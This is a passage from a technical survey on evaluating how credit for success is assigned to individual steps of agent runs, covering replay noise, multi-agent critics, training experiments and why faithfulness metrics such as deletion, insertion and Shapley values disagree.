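Fifteen replays per turn were too few. At 1,184 of the 1,768 turns with four alternatives, all fifteen replays (three per action) failed, so the measured effect was zero. But an action that fails all three replays could still have a success rate of up to 63 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound), so these zeros rule out only very large effects.

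Nonzero effects were no more reliable. The effect is zero only if the original action and the alternatives succeed at exactly the same rate, so a single success among the fifteen replays always produces a nonzero effect, whichever action it came from. A check added in the current version of the paper shows that randomly reassigning each turn's successes among its fifteen replays would give 537 nonzero effects on average, close to the actual count of 540. This undermines the first version's interpretation of the nonzero effects, found at 30.5 percent of turns, as a sign of structure in the task. A 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero at only 24 turns.

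### How well replay agrees with itself

Zhang then measured 172 of these turns more thoroughly, four from each of 43 runs. Each original action and each of its four alternatives got 16 new replays in one bank (A) and another 16 in a separate bank (B). The 27,520 replays took 28 hours of computing on an A100 GPU and 82 million tokens. The table shows how well effects from part or all of bank A agree with those from the whole of bank B:

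| Replays per action in bank A | Pearson | Pooled Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

More replays improved agreement on the size of the effects much more than agreement on their order. This is probably because the few large effects, which dominate Pearson's correlation, appear in both banks, while the order of the many steps with effects near zero is largely noise. Even with 16 replays per action, the confidence interval excluded zero for only one turn in bank A and three in bank B.

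Zhang set 0.5 as the threshold for a stable order before looking at the outcomes. The pooled Spearman correlation fell below it, though its 95 percent interval (0.13 to 0.52) includes 0.5. The order within runs was more stable, with a median correlation of 0.600 across the 29 of 43 runs where the correlation was defined. Of the 258 pairs of turns from the same run, 150 had no tie in either bank, and the banks agreed on the order of 103 of those (69 percent, where chance would give 50).

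These figures also limit how well any credit method could score. If the noise in the two banks is independent, a method that gave every step its true effect would have an expected Pearson correlation of about 0.86 with one full bank (the square root of 0.736). Its expected correlation with the original three-replay effects would be only about 0.51, because those effects correlated at 0.439 with bank B.

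### Weak alignment and a changed verdict

Zhang compared both kinds of credit with the original three-replay effects. The median within-run Spearman correlation was 0.114 for the judge's credit (32 runs) and 0.019 for hindsight credit (37 runs).

The first version of the paper reported the same two medians and concluded that neither signal ranked steps better than a shuffled copy of itself. It compared each median's confidence interval with that of one shuffled copy and counted any overlap as a failure. This is a poor test, because two intervals can overlap even when the two quantities clearly differ.

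The current version uses a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles. The judge's median was higher than chance would easily explain (p = 0.0024 after correction for testing two signals), but hindsight credit's was not (p = 0.31). The judge therefore has a small positive association with replay. Zhang chose this test after seeing the earlier results, which somewhat weakens the evidence. A direct comparison with the single shuffled copy still shows no clear advantage for the judge, but that comparison is less sensitive. In simulations with a true correlation of about 0.4, the direct comparison detected the association 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 92 percent for the permutation test.

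Zhang also withdrew a claim about hindsight credit. The first version corrected for noise in the replays and concluded that the true correlation was close to zero at best. Zhang later tested the correction on simulated data with a nominal correlation of 0.30. The upper limit fell below 0.30 in 18.7 percent of simulations, well above the 5 percent maximum Zhang had set for this kind of error. In the same simulations, noise reduced a true correlation that averaged 0.245 to about 0.12, close to the judge's result. The low median for hindsight credit therefore doesn't show that there is no association.

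Results from the larger banks were inconclusive. Against all 16 replays in bank B, the median Spearman's rho was 0.775 for the judge (13 runs, interval 0 to 0.775) and 0.200 for hindsight credit (23 runs, interval −0.316 to 0.600), with only four steps per run. The judge's median is less impressive than it looks, because rho is exactly 0.775 when the judge marks down the step with the lowest of four distinct effects and gives the other three the same score.

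Hindsight credit mostly followed how likely the agent was to take the action. Its median within-run correlation with that probability was 0.86, compared with −0.03 between the probability and the measured effects. Some correlation is inevitable because the formula uses the probability of the same action with one extra line in the prompt. In one run, the agent was stuck in a loop, picking up the same cloth with a probability of at least 0.9998 at each of the three repetitions that Zhang examined. Credit was highest at such steps, but their measured effects were +0.33, −0.17 and +0.25. A nearby step that the agent had only an 11 percent chance of taking also had an effect of +0.33. These effects are rough estimates from fifteen replays per step, so the example only illustrates the problem.

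Judge credit has a different weakness in that it depends on the judge. On 224 turns, GPT-4.1 gave the same mark as Qwen2.5-72B 74 percent of the time, and their scores had a pooled rank correlation of 0.48. *Agent Step Value* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found a similar problem when scoring the same recorded steps in different ways. The steps came from agents answering questions about medical papers, and each was scored by the change in support for the target answer from before the step to after it. The sign of the score differed between evaluation set-ups in 48.3 percent of comparisons, but between repeats of the same set-up in only 0.3 percent. Both results show that part of the credit comes from the evaluator, but neither establishes which scores are right.

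### Choosing where to retry a failed run

Credit that ranks steps poorly might still help find a good place to retry. Zhang tested this on the 30 failed runs among the 43. In each run, a rule picked the lowest-scored of the four measured turns. Zhang then used the replays in bank A to choose the best of the four alternatives at that turn, and those in bank B to measure how often it succeeded. Keeping the banks separate prevents an alternative that was merely lucky in bank A from inflating the result.

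| Basis for choosing the turn | Success with the chosen alternative | Success with the original action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Agent's own probability | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Judge credit | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |
| Random turn | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |

Retrying with another action at the turns selected by hindsight credit probably helped, with a gain of 8.54 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6). But the chosen alternative succeeded only 3.33 points more often than one at a random turn (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Hindsight credit and the agent's own probability selected the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results are not independent.

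Zhang split the 8.54 points into three parts. Switching to the best-tested alternative gained an average of 3.75 points across all four turns, so this part did not depend on step credit. Another 2.45 points came from hindsight credit picking turns where the original action did unusually badly. The remaining 2.34 points came from higher success at the chosen turns than at an average turn, and the interval for that part also includes zero. Thirty runs are too few to settle the question. Zhang estimates that an experiment of this size would detect a true five-point advantage over a random turn only about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for 80 runs.

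Including the run's outcome in the method's input did not help either. Removing the line that reveals it changed which turn the method chose in 7 of the 30 runs, but the success rate stayed at 10.2 percent.

Most of the benefit seemed to come from testing the alternatives. At the turns chosen by hindsight credit, the alternative that did best in testing succeeded 7.5 points more often than the first one on the list. Zhang then repeated the experiment with new replays and let the method choose from nearly all the turns in each run instead of four. The advantage fell to 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8. The cause of the drop is unclear because both the replays and the available turns changed. Still, the 7.5 points are not a dependable estimate of the benefit of testing alternatives.

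### Critics that predict well and assign credit badly

Moghaddasi's benchmark, FLARE (November 2026), simulates a wildfire on a 64-by-64 grid. Eight conventional reinforcement learning agents try to contain it: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. At every step, each agent picks one of 20 actions that combine a move with a way of suppressing the fire.

The critics in the test follow COMA, a method from 2018 for dividing a team's reward among its members. A COMA critic predicts the team's return $q(b)$ for each action $b$ that an agent could take. To get the credit for an action, COMA subtracts the critic's average prediction, in which each action counts in proportion to its probability under the agent's policy:

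$$c(b) = q(b) - \sum_{b'} \pi(b' \mid h)\,q(b').$$

Moghaddasi replayed the episode to its end 16 times from each of the 20 actions, using the same random events for every action, and put the measured returns into the same formula. The test covered eight agents at eight moments for each of four critics. It compares alternative actions at one moment, whereas Zhang's audit compares steps along a run. FLARE therefore cannot show whether a critic can identify the decisive moments of an episode.

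The four critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on the critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave them different credit.

A critic can do this because most of the variation in return comes from the fire. Suppose returns differ by 0.30 between moments, while choosing a different action changes the return by only 0.001. Prediction errors of 0.01 barely reduce the R², but if they vary from action to action, they can hide the differences that credit should capture, which are a tenth as large. Training also gives the critic an outcome only for the action the agent took, so its values for the other 19 depend on what it has learned from other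 moments.

The ratio of 9 to 16 is probably an underestimate, because noise inflates the replay credit and brings it closer to the critics' exaggerated numbers. With 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the episode, the critics' credit was 20 to 42 times too large.

Credit that is too large might not harm training by itself, since the training algorithm rescales credit within each batch. How credit ranks the actions would matter more, but Moghaddasi could not assess the ranking. With 16 replays per action, the differences between actions were about as large as the noise, and for one critic even 256 replays per action did not reach the precision Moghaddasi had required in advance.

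The order can also be checked without replays, by comparing it between agents. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between agents. The same order seems unlikely to be right for both a crew at the edge of the fire and an aircraft out of water. Untrained critics had equally similar rankings, so training had not made the rankings more specific to each agent.

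### Credit within teams of language models

Replay is easier to set up for teams of language models that only exchange text, because the conversation so far determines the state. Chen and colleagues (2026) rely on this in C3, a method for training such teams. Their credit fidelity measure, as Zhang describes it, compares the credit a method assigns with a reference from replay in which the agents' continuation policy is held fixed. They applied it to C3 and two other training methods, MAPPO and MAGRPO, on mathematics and programming tasks. The measure is more informative about MAPPO and MAGRPO than about C3, which has a built-in advantage because it also computes credit by replay.

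*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026), which improves the prompts of several agents that work together, tests credit without any such intervention. It runs the team on the same question with several sets of prompts. A language model then compares the transcripts and final scores and gives each agent a credit between −1 and 1. An optimiser for each agent uses the average credit to write better prompts.

Zehle checked the credit by correlating it with the whole system's score, and concluded that it carries information about individual agents beyond that score. But a low correlation could also mean that the credit is noise. The runs don't separate the agents' contributions either, because each set of prompts changes all the agents at once. Changing one agent's prompt while keeping the others fixed would measure that agent's effect directly.

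CANTANTE produced better prompts on two of three benchmarks. Accuracy reached 41.9 percent on programming problems, compared with 23.0 percent for the best competing optimiser, and 82.3 percent on school mathematics, compared with 69.8 percent. On questions that require several searches, it scored 11.9 percent against 14.2 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Replacing the agents' credit with the system's score removed most of the gains, so the credit evidently helped the optimiser, but whether it matched the agents' actual effects remains untested.

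### Whether agreement predicts better training

A credit method can have a low rank correlation with measured effects and still train an agent well. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each step changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the credit, $a_t$ the action and $h_t$ the history before it. Now add to the credit a number $b(h_t)$, called a baseline, that depends on the history but not on the action. Averaged over the actions that the agent might take, the addition contributes

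$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline can make individual updates noisier or less noisy, but on average it does not change what the agent learns.

Subtracting a baseline from a step's credit can change the order of the steps without changing the expected gradient. Method Y gives the steps of the four-step run credits of 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which match the order of the leave-one-out effects. Subtracting 0.80 from the credit of whatever action the agent takes first leaves 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The login, which is the first step, now ranks last, and Spearman's rho drops from 1.00 to −0.33.

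The reverse can also happen. Suppose a method gives the first step a credit of 0.80 whether or not the agent logs in, and gives every later step a fixed credit that matches its effect in this run. Its rank correlation for the run is perfect, but the credit is only a baseline, so on average the agent learns nothing from it. Training depends on how credit differs between actions at the same point, which FLARE measures. Subtracting the average over the agent's actions removes any baseline from FLARE's comparison.

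The experiments leave the link between agreement and training open. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B with different kinds of credit, three times each, and tested the results on 128 new household tasks:

| Credit used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.2% |
| Outcome only | 44.0% |
| Judge | 44.5% |
| Judge, shuffled | 40.9% |
| Hindsight | 37.0% |
| Hindsight, shuffled | 39.3% |
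| Hindsight, inverted | 29.7% |
| Coarse replay | 37.8% |

None of Zhang's six planned comparisons gave a clear result. The low score for inverted credit comes mostly from one training run, in which the agent began writing actions in an invalid format. Without that run, inverted credit scored 1.6 points higher than the original. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect ranged from 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison.

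The amount of training also varied. The code dropped steps with zero credit, so some versions made 112 parameter updates per round and others only 8. The paper originally attributed the differences between the trained models to this, but it now says that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the content of the credit. A fair comparison of credit methods would give each one the same number of updates.

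The current version adds a pilot with six rounds of training and 768 episodes for each kind of credit. Success fell from 60.2 to 54.7 percent with hindsight credit, from 60.2 to 56.3 percent with the same credit computed without knowledge of the outcome, and from 61.7 to 57.0 percent with the outcome alone. Hindsight credit was 1.6 points ahead of the same credit without hindsight after three rounds and 1.6 points behind it after six. Each difference is two tasks out of 128, so the pilot provides no evidence for or against hindsight.

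FLARE has the clearest evidence that credit from replay can improve training. Moghaddasi trained teams with four kinds of feedback, eight times each, and measured a burn score based on how much of the map burned and for how long. The score was 26.6 percent when all agents shared one reward and 20.9 percent when their reward came from replay. Replay did better than the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs. Credit from a COMA critic gave 27.0 percent, no better than the shared reward. Half of the COMA teams had stopped learning because their action scores had hit a limit in the software, but removing the limit did not help.

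This fits the idea that more accurate credit trains better agents, but it does not show that accuracy is the cause. A simple reward for suppressing fire in or next to burning cells, with no replay, also beat the shared reward, at 24.7 percent. The replay reward repeats only one step without the agent's suppression and counts how much more burns in that step, whereas the credit that Moghaddasi used to grade the critics follows each action to the end of the episode. If two crews treat the same cell in the same way, both get a replay reward of zero, just as each of the two searches in the four-step run has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Training with the replay reward still gave the best results of the four.

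## Why the metrics disagree about one credit method

Methods X and Y have both scored the same four-step run, and every success probability in that run is known exactly. Six of the scores from earlier sections compare them as follows:

| Metric | X | Y | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.244 | 0.219 | Y |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.606 | 0.431 | X |
| Comprehensiveness, top two steps (high is good) | 0.80 | 0.85 | Y |
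| Sufficiency, top two steps (low is good) | 0.05 | 0.80 | X |
| Spearman's rho with leave-one-out effects | 0.32 | 1.00 | Y |
| Spearman's rho with Shapley values | 0.95 | 0.33 | X |

Each method wins three times. The run and the credit are the same in every row, so the disagreement must come from which steps the experimenter keeps in the replays and how the score is calculated from the results.

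### Which runs decide each result

Y's wins on deletion and comprehensiveness come from runs that have already lost their login, where only the format check still makes a difference.

X's wins on insertion and sufficiency come from runs that keep only the login and one other step. These runs succeed 90 percent of the time if the other step is a search and 15 percent if it is the format check.

The leave-one-out effects come from the full run and the four runs that each lack one step. Removing either search leaves the other as a backup, so both look useless. The Shapley values use all 16 sets of steps, including those with the login but without the other search, where a search is worth 0.80.

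Because this run has only four steps, removing two and keeping two both leave two. In a 30-step run with a cut-off of three, comprehensiveness tests the run with 27 steps left, and sufficiency tests it with only three.

Covert and colleagues describe several ways of valuing a feature as different weightings of the same quantity, the change in output when the feature joins a set of others. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the set of all other features. The opposite extreme, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists as the leave-one-in value, puts it all on the empty set. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each size of set, and the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set. For the four-step run they are:

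| Step | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-in | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: log in | 0.80 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.60 |
| B: first search | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.20 |
| C: second search | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.20 |
| D: check the format | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding a search to the empty run or removing one from the full run changes nothing, so measuring only those two cases would suggest that the searches do nothing. The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the steps in the same order, but the Shapley values sum to 0.85, the actual difference between the full run and the empty one, while the Banzhaf values sum to 1.05. Covert and colleagues note that whether this sum matters may depend on how the values are used.

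### When the effects add up

Suppose instead that each step contributed a fixed amount $w_i$, whatever the other steps were:

$$v(S) = v(\text{none}) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

All four columns of the last table would then be identical. Removing $k$ steps would lower success by the sum of their effects, so removing the $k$ steps with the largest effects would lower it most, and keeping only those steps would preserve the most success. With exact measurement and no ties, ranking steps by effect would therefore give the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every cut-off, the best result on both areas, and a rank correlation of 1.

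The metrics can disagree about two imperfect rankings of the same steps. Take four steps with additive effects of 0.30, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.05, and a success rate of 0.10 without any of them. Method P swaps the first two steps and method Q swaps the last two. Comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is 0.28 for P and 0.30 for Q. At $k = 2$ they tie, and at $k = 3$ P scores higher, 0.78 to 0.63. P also has the larger insertion area, 0.614 against 0.581, because the two steps it swaps have nearly equal effects. Spearman's rho is 0.80 for both.

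Additive effects also tie comprehensiveness to sufficiency. If $T_k$ is the set of top-credited steps and $N = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, the definitions give

$$C_k + S_k - N = v(\text{all}) - v(T_k) - v(\text{all} \setminus T_k) + v(\text{none}).$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between the group of top steps and the group of remaining steps, which is zero when effects add up. At $k = 2$ it is 0 for X and 0.80 for Y, because Y's choice separates the login from both searches. An experimenter who reports normalised scores already has the numbers needed to calculate it. A large value means that comprehensiveness and sufficiency may disagree. A zero is less informative because it can occur even in a run with strong interactions, as it does for X.

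### Other sources of disagreement

Curves, rank correlations and the standard versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the credit, while squared error depends on its size. Consider a run of three steps with additive effects of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10:

| Credit | Order | Spearman | Pearson | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
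| 5.00, 2.00, 1.00 | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.10 |
| 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 | correct | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.025 |
| 0.50, 0.14, 0.16 | last two swapped | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The credit in the top two rows puts the steps in the same order and differs only in scale, so both rows get a perfect score on every order-based metric. In training, however, the larger numbers act like a learning rate ten times higher unless the algorithm rescales them. The credit in the third row is nearly equal across steps, so it would reinforce the least useful step almost as strongly as the decisive one. The third row still scores better than the last row on Spearman's rho, but worse on squared error and Pearson's correlation.

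The metrics also differ in how much weight they give the top-ranked steps. The *ERASER* cut-offs select the top 1, 2, 3, 6 and 15 steps of a 30-step run. If the steps' effects add up and are all different, a method that orders the top 15 correctly and reverses the bottom 15 gets the best possible comprehensiveness at each cut-off, but its rho is only 0.75. A method that reverses only the top three steps has a rho of 0.998 but loses comprehensiveness at the first two cut-offs. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks the first method higher and rho ranks the second higher, even though the steps don't interact.

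Changing the replacement rule changes the effects. Using redraws instead of null actions lowers Y's rho against the leave-one-out effects from 1.00 to 0.78. Y still beats X here, but a different replacement can reverse a ranking, as Picard and colleagues showed for images.

Noise can reverse a result. With 16 replays per estimate, X would appear better than Y on deletion about one time in five, even though Y is better.

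The remedy depends on the source:

| Source of disagreement | Would additive effects remove it? | Would more replays remove it? | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | yes | no | compute $C_k + S_k - N$ |
| Order against size | no | no | report squared error beside a rank score |
| Weight on the first steps | no | no | compare an area with a rank correlation |
| Cut-off | no | no | report several values of $k$ |
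| Replacement | no | no | repeat the test with another rule |
| Noise | no | yes | repeat the test with fresh replays |

### Disagreement in practice

Researchers have documented such disagreements mainly for images and text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ranked the pixels of 10,000 small photographs using four attribution methods for their image classifier and an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. They then removed up to 100 of each photograph's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. Removing a trajectory's steps from least to most relevant traces the insertion curve backwards, so a disagreement between the two removal orders resembles one between deletion and insertion.

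The two removal orders gave opposite rankings of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the best method was either gradient times input or SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values), depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

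Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, methods that resemble edge detectors give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP assign negative scores, so removing the least relevant pixels first meant starting with those scored as evidence against the classifier's answer. The classifier was already more than 99 percent confident on 59 percent of the images, so removing such pixels could hardly raise its confidence. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80 percent, both methods beat a random order. Similarly, if an agent already succeeds almost every time, removing a harmful step would barely raise its success rate.

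They also asked whether a single metric ranks the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With agreement this low, an average over many images, however precise, is a poor guide to the ranking on the next image. The metrics are not necessarily faulty, because different methods may be better on different images.

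The study's correlations between metrics are harder to interpret. For SHAP, the scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Tomsett and colleagues define both scores as an average fall in confidence, which should be large when the most relevant pixels are removed first and small when the least relevant are. If the two scores agreed, their correlation should therefore be negative. Unless they reversed a sign without mentioning it, the positive correlation probably means that the classifier loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. They present all these results as an illustration, from one classifier, of what can go wrong.

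Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that two metrics reversed the best and worst of four attribution methods on a single film review. LIME was the best and word omission, the textual version of leave-one-out, was the worst by the share of words that had to be removed before the classifier changed its answer. The two methods swapped places when measured by sufficiency.

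To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a metric rates the real attribution as better than a random one. Zhao and Aletras later used it to test their soft scores. Chan and colleagues compared six metrics on three datasets and two classifiers. Diagnosticity was about 76 percent for comprehensiveness and about 74 percent for sufficiency. For a test of whether removing the top word changes the answer, it was only 8 and 10 percent on the two classifiers. Most of that shortfall must be ties, because the test gives only 0 or 1 and removing one word rarely changes the answer.

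Diagnosticity assumes that the real methods are right, which is a problem when comparing two of them. In the four-step run, deletion scores X above a random order 75 percent of the time and Y 92 percent of the time, counting ties as failures. Insertion does so 67 percent of the time for X and only 33 percent for Y. Deletion therefore has the higher average over both methods, 83 percent against 50. Most of that lead comes from assuming that Y's credit is good, and insertion's poor result for Y may be correct.

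Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this assumption by editing what language models believe. They gave one copy of a model the false belief that Rihanna is a researcher and another the belief that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful for the first copy but not the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

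Of seven metrics for written explanations tested on four tasks and two models, none scored significantly above the 0.50 expected from guessing in every one of the eight task-model combinations. The most reliable metric, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight, but the difference was significant in only five. On one task, the metric that replaces the reasoning with filler text scored 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other.

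Some of these failures may be due to the edits. On the analogy task, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one less than half the time, which suggests that the edits had not instilled the new beliefs. The form of the metric also affected the scores. Cutting the reasoning short scored 0.75 on the fact-checking task when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in the answer's probability, but 0.03 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. An agent's success is also a yes-or-no outcome, so a test with one replay per estimate would also produce many ties.

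*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports another difference between adding and removing. It applied SHAP to features extracted from a language model's internal activations. When an edit inserted sentiment into a text, the attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features, where 0.5 is chance. When an edit deleted sentiment, they scored no higher than 0.52, even though a readout registered the deletion correctly in 77 percent of cases. This is probably because the deletion shifted many features by amounts too small to detect.

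None of these experiments involves the steps of an agent's run. The closest evidence for agents comes from Zhang's two banks of replays, where the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the banks differed by 0.41 at 16 replays per action (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.60). Agreement on size can therefore differ from agreement on order with real agents, although this evidence compares replay with itself rather than one credit method with another.

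### Different claims or poor measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most such disagreements are about what an explanation claims. They write a faithfulness metric as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr],$$

where $\nu$ selects the comparisons to make for the explanation $e$, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published metrics this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Applied to steps, the division looks like this:

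| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | runs without the top 0, 1, 2, … steps | success should be low | weighted mean |
| Insertion area | runs with only the top 0, 1, 2, … steps | success should be high | weighted mean |
| Comprehensiveness | the run without the top $k$ steps | success should fall | none needed |
| Sufficiency | the run with only the top $k$ steps | success should hold up | none needed |
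| Correlation with leave-one-out effects | runs that lack one step | credit paired with the fall in success | rank correlation |

Correlation with Shapley values fits less neatly, because the experimenter first has to average many comparisons for each step.

Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a case where three metrics choose three different winners. Their model has four features, and restoring a feature never lowers its output. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores are:

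| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency, top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness, top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Infidelity here changes one feature at a time. The attribution in the top row matches every leave-one-out effect exactly, but it has the worst score on both of the other metrics.

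Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, they might agree on that but make different claims precise, or their metrics might measure one agreed quantity imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second reason. All eight metrics score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But a list of important features can mean that the output depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict the effect of changing them. More careful measurement would not settle which of these is meant.

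The main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit worsen an applicant's score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments worsen it by 3 points and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would recover all 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. Dividing the joint effect makes sense for apportioning responsibility but hides the most useful correction. Measuring single corrections would instead miss both factors if either alone were enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting just one would change nothing.

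The argument applies well to X and Y, whose conflict involves no measurement error. However, a metric can test a claim accurately and still be useless if nobody needs it tested. Y leads on deletion because of what a format check adds to a run that has lost its login, and few developers would want to know that.

Other disagreements come from poor measurement. If a deletion score depends on how a classifier reacts to a patch of grey it has never seen, or on luck in 16 replays, calling it a different claim does not make it more informative. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and a measurement problem in others. Repeating a test can help separate the two, because more replays should shrink a disagreement caused by noise but will never make deletion and insertion agree about X and Y.

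The edge detector may have done well because the pixels it ranked lowest really were dispensable, which would make its ranking of them roughly correct even though it used no information about the classifier. A removal test checks whether a ranking matches the model's behaviour, and a method's ranking can match for reasons unrelated to the model. To check for this, Møller and colleagues also randomised the classifier's weights and measured how similar the attributions were before and after. An edge detector would fail this check because its output would not change. Moghaddasi found that action rankings were as similar across agents with untrained critics as with trained ones, which raises the same concern about step credit.

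### Matching the metric to the claim

To repair failed runs, a developer needs to know whether changing one step would help. A suitable test replaces the most blamed step in each run and compares the rise in success with the rise from replacing a randomly chosen step under the same replacement rule. Liu and Li describe ErrorProbe, a system that first narrows the search by tracing dependencies back from the visible symptom, then checks the candidate steps by execution. For this purpose, a credit method should not divide joint effects among steps. In Shah's example of a failure that requires two errors, fixing either one prevents the failure, so a Shapley value of about one half for each understates the effect of a single repair. If either error alone is enough to cause the failure, the developer has to test corrections in pairs.

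Sufficiency is the right metric for finding a minimal set of steps, for example to shorten or summarise a run. The experimenter should also remove each kept step in turn to see whether the set can shrink further. For X's top two steps, removing either lowers success to 0.10, so both are necessary. Low comprehensiveness doesn't count against a minimal set, because the discarded steps may include a backup. There may also be several minimal sets. The login works equally well with either search, so a metric that accepts only one set would penalise a correct answer.

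When credit is used to weight a training update, the update depends on how credit differs between actions at the same point. Credit should therefore be compared with the replayed success rates of those alternative actions, for example by squared error. None of the six scores at the start of this section measures that match, so they cannot show whether X or Y would train a better agent. Zhang lists rank agreement, calibrated size, step correctness, value for recovery and usefulness in training as five separate targets. Even credit that matches the replayed success rates well still needs to be tested in a training comparison.

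Rank correlation with measured effects suits the more modest claim that a method that uses less compute can replace replay. The measured effects used as the reference should come from the replay measurement that the method is meant to replace.

### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it is no fault for an attribution to depend on its baseline, the reference input that stands for missing features. The fault lies in leaving the baseline unstated or presenting the result as the only correct one. The same applies to the replacement rule and the other choices behind a step-credit score. A reader can interpret such a score only if the report gives:

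1. the claim that the credit is meant to support;
2. the replacement rule, and whether the later steps stay as recorded or the agent decides them again;
3. the agent, the outcome and the selection of runs, with separate results for successful and failed ones;
4. the cut-offs or set sizes, chosen before seeing the results, and the treatment of ties and negative credit;
5. the success rates of the full run and of the run with every step replaced, along with the score of a random order;
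6. the number of replays per estimate, and an interval for the difference between methods;
7. the way the runs were combined, and how many had an undefined score.

When replay provides the ranking, Zhang also recommends reporting how well independent replays agree on the order, beside the size of their errors.

Tomsett and colleagues advise using several metrics and examining where they disagree, as do Sarpong and Commey. Counting wins does not replace that examination. For example, adding Kendall's tau against the leave-one-out effects to the six scores would give Y a fourth win, but tau would mostly repeat what Spearman's rho already measures.

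For a claim about minimal sets, the result for X could be reported clearly in one sentence: "Keeping the two steps that X ranks highest as recorded and replacing the rest with null actions gives a 90 percent success rate, compared with 95 percent for the full run, 39 percent for an average pair of steps and 10 percent with every step replaced."
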